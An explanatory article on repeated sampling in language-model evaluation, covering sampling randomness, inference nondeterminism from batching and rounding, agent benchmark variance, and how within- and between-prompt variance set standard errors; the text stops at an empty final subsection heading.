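# Repeated Sampling of the Same Prompt: Uncertainty in a Model's Outputs and Uncertainty About the Model

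## What is uncertain when a generative model is tested

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, code, images or other material in response to an instruction. People test such models by giving them a list of tasks and counting the correct answers. The count depends partly on chance, because most generative models pick each piece of their output with some randomness, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeated sampling means giving the model the same task several times and averaging the results, which reduces the effect of this randomness. But people often use "uncertainty" in a model's results to mean other things as well, and repeated sampling does very little to reduce some of them.

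Suppose a tester puts one arithmetic question to a model five times and gets three correct answers. The score of 60% is at best a rough estimate of how often this model gets this question right when run in this way. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would get exactly three right in about 31% of such five-try tests, and a model with an 80% chance would do so in about 20%. The score is a poor guide to how the model would do on the next question, and no guide to whether the developer would get an equally good model by training it again.

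The input is the *prompt*, and each output the model generates from it is a *sample*. The model under test is a *checkpoint*, one fixed set of trained weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, often called parameters). A *grader*, which may be a program that runs the submitted code, a person, or another model, turns each output into a score. In the simplest case, the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Engineers use slightly different words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a test with its success criteria a "task" and one attempt at it a "trial". It also notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. That rate is the *success probability*, p_i, the chance that a given checkpoint, at given settings, answers prompt i correctly. The settings include the *temperature*, which controls how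 random the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) is.

A *benchmark* is a collection of N prompts with a grader. Its score is the average result over the prompts, with K samples of each, and K is very often 1. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how widely a quantity scatters. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates, so it is undefined until someone specifies what the score is meant to estimate.

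### A benchmark of 100 prompts

If a checkpoint has success probability 1 on 40 of a benchmark's 100 prompts, 0.5 on another 40, and 0 on the last 20, its true average is (40 × 1 + 40 × 0.5 + 20 × 0) / 100, or 60%.

Nobody running the test sees those probabilities. In one pass through the benchmark, the model answers the 40 certain questions correctly, plus some of the 40 it has a 50% chance of getting right. About 19 passes in 20 will score between 54% and 66%. Two passes by the same model could easily score 57% and 63%, a difference that would look like improvement on a chart.

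No single prompt in the invented benchmark has a 60% chance of success; 60% is the average. The average would be the same if the checkpoint always solved 60 of the 100 prompts and never solved the other 40, in which case every pass would score exactly 60%. It would also be the same if every prompt had a 0.6 chance of success, in which case single passes would range from roughly 50% to 70%. Telling these cases apart takes repeated passes, which show which prompts flip between right and wrong. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems and found that, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. In the invented benchmark that figure would be about 62%, so its results vary more between runs than theirs did. They used a low temperature, though, and their problems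 tended to be either easy or far too hard for a given model.

The flipping on the middle 40 prompts is *output-level uncertainty*, the spread of outputs that one checkpoint gives to one prompt at fixed settings. Someone who knew every p_i exactly still could not predict the next answer on those prompts with certainty, just as someone who knows a die is fair cannot predict the next throw. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the effect of this uncertainty on scores prediction noise. A checkpoint can start afresh each time, but Wang notes that the same thing cannot be measured cleanly in people because they cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts.

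### Three kinds of ignorance about the model

*Model-level uncertainty* is a lack of knowledge about the model itself. The phrase has at least three meanings, and each requires different evidence.

One uncertainty is about the checkpoint's true average score. A basketball scout who has seen a player take 20 free throws has a fair idea of her long-run rate, and a better one after 200. Repeated sampling improves the estimate of the checkpoint's average in the same way, up to a limit that depends on what the scores are averaged over.

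Wang gives the example of a driving knowledge test whose questions the authority publishes in advance. A learner can memorise the list, and only performance on that list matters for passing. If the aim is to learn whether someone can drive, the questions are just a few of the many an examiner might have asked. A benchmark score can likewise be used to estimate two different targets. The *fixed-set target* is the checkpoint's true average on exactly the prompts in the benchmark. The *population target* is its true average on all prompts of the kind the benchmark was drawn from. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call the two "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

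For the 100 prompts above, the fixed-set target is 60%, and a tester can estimate it as precisely as she likes with enough repeats. The population target is unknown. A second set of 100 prompts from the same source might contain 35 that the checkpoint always solves, 45 that it solves half the time and 20 that it never solves, for a true average of 57.5%. Asking the original 100 prompts a thousand times each would not reveal this. Removing the randomness from the outputs would not help either. Wang imagines a model that answers 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness and gets 50 right. With another 100 questions from the same source, the count would typically move by about five.

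The choice of which quantity to estimate can change the conclusion of a test. In *New Report*, a summary of work by Keller and colleagues, NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because comparing generalized accuracy requires accounting for chance in which questions the benchmark contains.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the usual standard error for the population target by assuming that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Few benchmarks are built that way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions, while 27.0% relied at least partly on conveniently available data. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems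 from a coding site, and they call the population reading of their data an idealisation. An error bar for the population target therefore accounts for chance variation in which prompts were drawn, but not for bias in how they were chosen.

The second meaning, *parameter uncertainty*, is uncertainty about which weights are right, given the training data. Training data rarely single out one set of weights, because many different sets would fit the data about equally well. A cook who tries to reconstruct a restaurant dish after two tastings has the same problem, since several recipes fit what she tasted. Making one of them 20 times will show her how that recipe turns out, but not whether it is the right one. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes parameter uncertainty as the degree to which training data inform a particular prediction,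 and measures it by how much the predicted probability would vary across different settings of the weights. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that has to work in a language with little written material. Confusingly, the survey also calls this "model uncertainty".

The third meaning concerns the training run. Two seedlings from one packet, in the same bed, grow to different heights, and measuring one of them ten times tells the gardener nothing about the other. Training a model likewise involves chance. A number called the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, and a different seed gives a different checkpoint from the same recipe. *Training-run variance* is the variance of a score across such checkpoints. The team behind *PolyPythias*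 (2025) made the idea concrete by training small language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, 45 runs in all. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, but some runs were outliers. (Researchers also speak of seeds at test time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), for instance, the 20 seeds belong to 20 evaluation runs of each finished model, so they change only the outputs.)

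The last two meanings are distinct, even though a new training run does produce new weights. For example, fitting a straight line to three scattered points by ordinary least squares gives the same line wherever the calculation starts, so the training-run variance is zero, but the slope is still very uncertain because there are only three points.

Much of the research literature divides these uncertainties into *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) observe that a coin toss counts as chance only until someone knows the full physical state of the coin, which shows that the uncertainty came from ignorance. They argue that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a chosen model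 of the situation. Usage supports this, since "epistemic" refers to different things in different papers, and readers have to check what is unknown in each case. Zhou and colleagues use it for uncertainty due to the limited number of problems in a benchmark, which more test problems would reduce. Grünefeld and colleagues use it for uncertainty about the model's weights, which more training data would reduce.

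### Who needs which

A company choosing a model for its customer-service desk will run one particular checkpoint. It needs to know the population target, which is that checkpoint's true average over the population of prompts, because its customers will not send the benchmark's prompts. Differences between training runs do not matter to the company unless the vendor replaces the checkpoint and keeps the same model name.

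A safety evaluator also judges a particular checkpoint, but the average may be the wrong summary of it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The evaluator wants to know the true rate of a failure that may be rare. Parameter uncertainty also matters to her in situations far from anything in the training data, where a checkpoint's consistency is not reassuring because it can give the same wrong answer every time.

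A researcher who wants to know whether training method B beats method A needs to know what other training runs of each method would give. One checkpoint from each method is a single draw from that method, however many outputs the researcher samples from it. In the project reported in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the team had been comparing training recipes on the untested assumption that running the same recipe twice would give the same score. When they changed only the training seed and turned off random choice in the outputs, scores still varied about twice as much as the usual error bar for a 1,000-question benchmark (plus or minus 3.4 percentage points) would imply. Other projects probably make the same untested assumption, but the factor of two may not apply to them, because it comes from a single project that adapted an existing model with a light form of further training.

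Published scores have often had no error bars. Miller wrote in 2024 that the industry habitually printed the highest number in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead was significant. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from 2024 or earlier and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe a single run per task as standard practice for agents (models that use tools over many steps) in papers, model releases and leaderboards. They ran each of their test configurations ten times on 500 software-repair tasks, and the best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. NAAIMES now tells evaluators to run several trials per item and report standard errors or intervals, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of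 the available statistical methods, still describes their adoption as uneven.

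## Why one prompt gives many different outputs

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, the network reads the prompt and the text written so far, and computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

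### Drawing one token

The formula is the *softmax*. If z_j is the logit of token j and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token j is

q_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_m exp(z_m / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Scotland and only three tokens have a real chance of starting the answer, an example adapted from *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026).

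| First token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| It | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Glasgow | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and each token's probability is its share of their sum, 11.11. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, which makes "Edinburgh" 54.6 times as likely as "Glasgow", up from 7.4 times. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, a rule called *greedy decoding*.

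Herbold and Lemmerich remark that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model, so a score at temperature 0 may be a poor guide to how the same checkpoint performs at temperature 1.

*Top-p* and *top-k* sampling also change the probabilities from which tokens are drawn. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, "Edinburgh" and "It" together cover 91.0%, so "Glasgow" is dropped and the other two rise to 73.1% and 26.9%. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Removing unlikely tokens matters in long outputs, because a bad token with a 0.1% chance at each step will turn up about once in every thousand tokens.

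The draw uses numbers that look random but are computed from a starting value, the random seed. The same seed always gives the same stream of numbers. In a simple scheme, a number between 0 and 0.665 selects "Edinburgh", one between 0.665 and 0.910 selects "It", and anything higher selects "Glasgow". If the next number in the stream is 0.70, the model writes "It". At temperature 0.5, the same 0.70 would have produced "Edinburgh". A seed therefore repeats an output only if the probabilities are the same and the request gets the same part of the stream. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tie the stream to the request rather than to its slot on the server, because the server may move a request to another slot while it is running.

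### From tokens to whole answers

The chance of a complete output is the product of the chances of its tokens. For a prompt x and an output y of L tokens,

P(y | x) = q(y_1 | x) × q(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × q(y_L | x, y_1, …, y_{L−1})

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose a model that opens with "It" always continues with "is", and then writes "Edinburgh" with probability 0.9 and "Glasgow" with probability 0.1. At temperature 1, the answer "It is Edinburgh" has probability 0.245 × 1 × 0.9, or about 22%. Adding the 66.5% for the plain "Edinburgh" gives this prompt a success probability of about 89%. In general, the success probability p_i is the total probability of all outputs the grader would mark correct on prompt i.

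Any single long text is very improbable. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at each of 1,000 steps, the model would produce the text made up entirely of those tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts. The wording therefore normally differs on every attempt, but most of these differences don't affect a benchmark score. The score depends on how the probability is divided between right and wrong answers.

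Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because it picks the most probable token at each step, regardless of what can follow. If token A has a 60% chance and then splits evenly between two continuations, each of those texts has a 30% chance. If token B has a 40% chance and only one possible continuation, its text has a 40% chance. Greedy decoding picks A, so it never produces the likelier text that starts with B.

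### Why temperature 0 still gives different outputs

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) describes an output as the result of applying a decoding rule to a series of token distributions, which depend on the prompt and the parameters. With the prompt and the checkpoint fixed, outputs can still differ if the distributions vary or the decoding rule is random. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) has no randomness of its own, so it gives the same answer every time if the distributions don't vary.

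Setting the temperature to 0 usually does not make a model give the same output every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

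The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010, so the total depends on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results. Many language models run in a 16-bit format, BF16, which holds between two and three decimal digits, and computing each logit takes a very long chain of such sums.

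The order changes because of other people's requests. A server groups requests into a *batch* because the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most models work far more efficiently that way. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a GPU adding a, b, c and d for a single request may split the job between two of its cores and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, there is enough work for each core to handle whole requests, so it computes a + b + c + d from left to right. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of the SGLang serving software, describes how a user can resubmit the same prompt and get a different answer because different requests happened to arrive alongside it.

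A more popular explanation is that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. But Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. The usual computation of a language model's output contains no operations whose order depends on which thread finishes first. Batching therefore seems to be the correct explanation, at least for ordinary servers. This does not undermine Yuan and colleagues' measurements, because they changed the batch size and the hardware on purpose.

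Most rounding errors don't change which token is chosen, because the most likely token usually leads by a wide margin. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change the choice. Yuan and colleagues show two answers to the same question that diverge at one word. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the second "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each word's probability shifted by about three percentage points, which is more than the word "rounding" suggests.

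After the first flip, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through an 8-billion-parameter model, then ran them again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, though, most matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

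Reasoning models are affected most, because they write out long chains of working before they answer and longer outputs contain more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. The two models without long reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points on the same test. On a larger set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged at some token.

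At 32-bit precision (FP32), only 2.2% of the reasoning model's answers to those 500 problems diverged, and the standard deviation on AIME fell to zero. FP32 roughly doubles both memory use and running time.

Rounding adds less variation at temperatures above 0. Yuan and colleagues also averaged 16 samples per AIME problem at temperature 0.7. Across six set-ups, the reasoning model's averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. They interpret this mostly as extra variance from limited precision. A simpler explanation is that when rounding flips a token, the model produces a new random sample instead of repeating the same one. Chance alone would easily spread averages of 480 graded answers by 1 to 2 points. With 64 samples per problem, the standard deviation in BF16 fell to 0.4, below the 0.7 in FP32, which fits the simpler explanation better.

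### What exact repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab proposed rewriting the *kernels*, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. On a test job of 1,000 requests, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, compared with 26 for ordinary software.

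The slowdown can be greater on busy servers. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests running together. When one of them needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the total dropped to about 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the throughput of large models by up to 74%.

Both teams looked for faster ways to make outputs repeatable. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but pad the batch with dummy entries while the model generates tokens, so that the batch always has the same size and the additions always happen in the same order. Their system handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant software. Gond and colleagues generate tokens quickly, recompute them in groups of fixed size, and go back to the last matching token if the two versions disagree. More than half of the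 requests required no backtracking, and requests that do not need repeatability skip the check.

Neither method guarantees the same answer on a different type of GPU. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of addition in a model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens. Those layers then produced bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia hardware. Their version ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method by Yuan's team, which uses FP32 arithmetic but allows the order of addition to differ between GPUs.

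Programs that offer a "deterministic" mode do not always produce repeatable results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call an inference system deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler always give exactly the same logits on a fixed model and configuration. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, with two attention kernels each. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the four combinations passed every comparison. On a smaller Gemma model, all four failed in every category of test, including comparisons that changed only the batch. A different logit does not necessarily change the token, so users would see a different answer less often than these failures suggest. Still, a tester who needs exact repeatability should check for it on the model in question. The team's own system passed all 5,488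 comparisons on seven models, though it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of either program.

### A repeatable answer is still one draw

Exact repeatability is useful for finding bugs, auditing a past decision or checking that a software update has changed nothing, but it does little to make a benchmark score more accurate. On the invented benchmark of 100 prompts, the checkpoint's true average is 60%. A tester who fixes the seed and runs a fully deterministic system might get 57% on every run, and with another seed might get 63% every time. Either score is three points off, and repeating the run with the same seed can't reveal the error because the result never changes.

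With greedy decoding on a deterministic system, every success probability is exactly 0 or 1, so one pass gives the fixed-set target for that configuration with no sampling error. But if customers will use the model at temperature 0.7, that score doesn't measure the performance they will get, which is one reason lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce variance. Some of the zeros and ones also depend on near-ties between tokens, which are decided by the order in which the software adds numbers. A new GPU or kernel version could decide them the other way.

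Yuan and colleagues reach a similar position from an engineering perspective. When resources allow, they advise testers to sample several times at a temperature above 0 and report the mean with error bars. For testers who can do only one greedy run, they recommend FP32.

### 60,000 agent runs

Small differences can grow larger when a model works as an agent, because one odd word can lead to a different command, and the command to a different view of the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this effect on 500 software-repair tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, which takes real issues from GitHub and uses automated tests to check the agent's fixes. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for programming), and the much larger Devstral-2. Each ran inside two *scaffolds*, the programs that pass a model's commands to its tools and return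 the results. The team built one of them, the minimal nano-agent. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE's developers used it in the model's training.

Each pairing ran through the benchmark ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend. The 12 configurations made 120 passes in total, with 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls. The table shows the average percentage of issues solved and the standard deviation across each configuration's ten passes.

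| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points overall. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature. At temperature 0, the spread was larger than at the recommended temperature in four of the six pairings and the same in the other two. With only ten passes, a standard deviation is uncertain by roughly a quarter, so none of the increases is convincing alone, but there is no sign of the reduction that many testers would expect. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's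 average score by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's averages hardly changed.

The team compared pairs of runs on the same issue and recorded the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of that token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was 9 at temperature 0.6 and 32 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) therefore delayed the divergence but did not prevent it. Runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their length.

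In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change a class called Paginator in the web framework Django. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the issue.

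Bjarnason's team did not measure how much of the variation at temperature 0 came from arithmetic and how much from the tools. In the Django case, the runs diverged before either had called a tool, so tools did not cause that split. The median split, at token 32 or 56, is probably too early for tool results to explain most of the others. Batching on the server is the more likely cause, though tools may well widen the gap later in a run. The variation is also useful, since giving an agent five tries at each issue raised the share it solved at least once by up to 24.9 percentage points.

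### Randomness in tools and surroundings

An agent's later prompts contain whatever its tools return, so the tools can introduce variation even if the model is perfectly repeatable. A search engine may return different pages on different days, or a program may time out on a busy machine.

Benchmark designers try to keep the environment the same between runs. For *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) built 106 office tasks on 23 real web applications, fixed the version of every program and restored the same starting data before each run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried one of the tasks, a staff grievance case, three times and earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the available marks. The researchers attribute this spread to small differences in sampling at decision points, and argue that the reset rules out the environment as a cause. The reset rules out leftover data but not differences in timing, such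 as a page loading more slowly in one run, so sampling is probably the main cause but perhaps not the only one.

Even the prompt can change without anyone editing it. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the hidden instructions, so a test that ran past midnight sent the model two versions of the same prompt. Up to 37.6% of the prompts then produced different outputs in comparisons that otherwise showed no difference. The effect looked like a hardware fault until the team held the date constant.

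Computing resources also affect scores. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Averaging repeated runs on a machine with too few resources will not remove this effect, because the shortage lowers the probabilities of success. More runs will only give a more precise estimate of the agent's score on that machine. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers first ran the tasks with more than enough time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that did not affect the scores.

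The software around a model also changes over months. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, note that agent benchmarks change after release as the outside software they rely on changes. A tester who takes five samples in January and five in June may be averaging over two slightly different tests, even with the same checkpoint, prompt and seed.

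## How repeated samples make a score more precise

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the random error in a benchmark score. The size of the reduction depends on the within-prompt variance W, which comes from variation in the model's outputs, and the between-prompt variance B, which comes from differences in difficulty between prompts. B matters only when the score has to hold for prompts outside the benchmark.

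### Deriving the variance of a score

Suppose a prompt has success probability p and each answer scores 1 or 0. A right answer lies 1 − p above the mean and occurs with probability p. A wrong answer lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance of a single result is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If a checkpoint solves a prompt with probability p, a single pass/fail result has variance p(1 − p). This variance is 0.25 when the checkpoint solves the prompt half the time, and zero when it always or never solves it. Averaging K independent results divides the variance by K, so the observed success rate on this prompt, p̂, has variance p(1 − p)/K.

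If the tester draws the prompt at random, p varies as well. The *law of total variance* covers this case: the total variance is the variance of the prompts' true averages plus the average of the variances within prompts. Wang calls these parts data variance and prediction variance. For a random prompt i with K samples,

Var(p̂_i) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/K = B + W/K

where E means the average over prompts. The score averages N such prompts, which divides the variance by N:

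variance for the population target = (B + W/K)/N

For the fixed-set target, the prompts stay the same, so each p_i is a constant and B drops out:

variance for the fixed-set target = W/(NK)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. If answers can earn partial credit, the variance of a prompt's scores replaces p(1 − p).

With right-or-wrong scoring, B and W add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the true average score. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) uses this to write W as μ − μ² − B. The average score therefore determines the total variance of a single result, but not how much of it comes from differences between prompts and how much from differences between outputs for the same prompt.

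The population formula assumes that the tester draws the prompts independently. Both formulas assume that samples are independent given the prompt, so someone who already knows p_i learns nothing about the next answer from the previous one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states both assumptions for a test with eight responses to each of 200 prompts. The answers can still be correlated for someone who does not know p_i, and B already accounts for this correlation. If the first answer to an unfamiliar prompt is right, the prompt is probably easy, and the next answer will probably be right too.

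The formulas fail when something other than the prompt's difficulty links the answers. If a server stores its first reply and returns it five times, the tester has five copies of one sample, and the output part of the variance stays at W instead of falling to W/5. Reusing one random seed on a deterministic system has the same effect. Even if the answers have a correlation of only 0.1 after accounting for the prompt's difficulty, no number of samples will bring the output part below a tenth of W. Zhou and colleagues list caching and drift in the provider's service as possible causes of such links. They could not rule out either, because they sent their five runs as batch requests and did not know in what order the providers processed them.

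### The 100 prompts again

For the invented benchmark, with 40 prompts at success probability 1, 40 at 0.5 and 20 at 0, the variances are

B = 0.4 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.6)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.14

W = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

They add up to 0.24, which is 0.6 × 0.4. The table shows the standard errors in percentage points. Its last column shows the standard errors a tester would get by treating all the outcomes as independent.

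| Samples per prompt (K) | Population target | Fixed-set target | All outcomes treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| No limit | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |

Taking five samples per prompt cuts the fixed-set error by more than half, but the population error by less than a fifth. More samples would keep reducing the error in the checkpoint's score on these exact prompts. However many samples are taken, the error in estimating its score on new prompts never falls below 3.7 points, because prompts vary in difficulty and the benchmark contains only 100 of them.

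### Why 500 answers are not 500 independent results

Five samples on each of 100 prompts produce 500 outcomes, and it is tempting to put them into the usual formula for a proportion:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points

The pooled standard error would be right for one answer to each of 500 different prompts. For five answers to each of 100 prompts, it is wrong for both targets. The correct standard error for the population is 4.0 points, so the pooled figure is too small by a factor of 1.8. For the fixed set, the correct standard error is 1.4 points, so the pooled figure is too large by a factor of about 1.5.

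For the population target, pooling ignores the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Two answers to a randomly chosen prompt have a correlation of

ρ = B/(B + W) = 0.14/0.24 = 0.58

which statisticians call the *intraclass correlation*. The true variance exceeds the pooled one by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ, the *design effect*. Here that is 1 + 4 × 0.58, or about 3.3, so the 500 answers are worth only 150 answers to separate prompts. The mistake gets worse as the tester works harder. At 100 samples per prompt, pooling gives an error of 0.5 points when the true one is 3.8.

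For the fixed-set target, pooling instead overstates the uncertainty, because it counts differences in difficulty between prompts as noise. Those differences stay the same when the test is repeated on the same prompts.

Zhou and colleagues tested models five times on each programming problem. The pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as needed for the problems tested. The team also simulated 1,000 sets of results for each of three models, using success probabilities that matched the model's estimated variances. The pooled 95% intervals contained the population average only 60% to 72% of the time, but they contained the average for the fixed set of problems at least 99.6% of the time.

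A tester who correctly averages the five answers to each prompt can still make another mistake by calculating the standard error as √(0.6 × 0.4/100). This gives 4.9 points, the standard error for a single pass, and so ignores the precision gained from the repeats. The formula is valid only when each prompt's score is 0 or 1. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models also applied it to fractional scores. Dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' average scores by √N avoids both mistakes.

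### The limit on the gain

As K grows, W/K shrinks towards zero and B/N remains. Unlimited repetition therefore reduces the population variance from (B + W)/N to B/N, a factor of

(B + W)/B = 1 + W/B

For the invented benchmark this is 1.71. Because the standard error is the square root of the variance, it falls by a factor of only 1.31, from 4.9 to 3.7 points. Most of the gain comes from the first few samples, since two samples always remove half of the output part of the variance and five remove four fifths.

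The limit varies widely between benchmarks with the same average score. If the checkpoint always solved 60 of the 100 prompts and never solved the other 40, B would be 0.24, W would be zero, and repetition would not make the score more precise. If every prompt had a success probability of 0.6, B would be zero and W would be 0.24, so there would be no limit, and a thousand samples of one prompt would give as precise a score as one sample of each of a thousand prompts. In both cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points for a single pass.

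Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which success probabilities lie evenly between 0 and 1. The average of p is then 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3, which makes W = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and B = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The ratio W/B is 2 and the limit is 3. Relative to a single pass, K samples multiply the variance by

(1 + 2/K)/3

Two samples per prompt cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. The even spread is assumed for easy arithmetic, and the largest possible cut is smaller on benchmarks with many prompts that a model always or never solves. Miller generally advises choosing K large enough that W/K is much smaller than B, since further samples then have little effect on the standard error.

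### Estimating W and B from results

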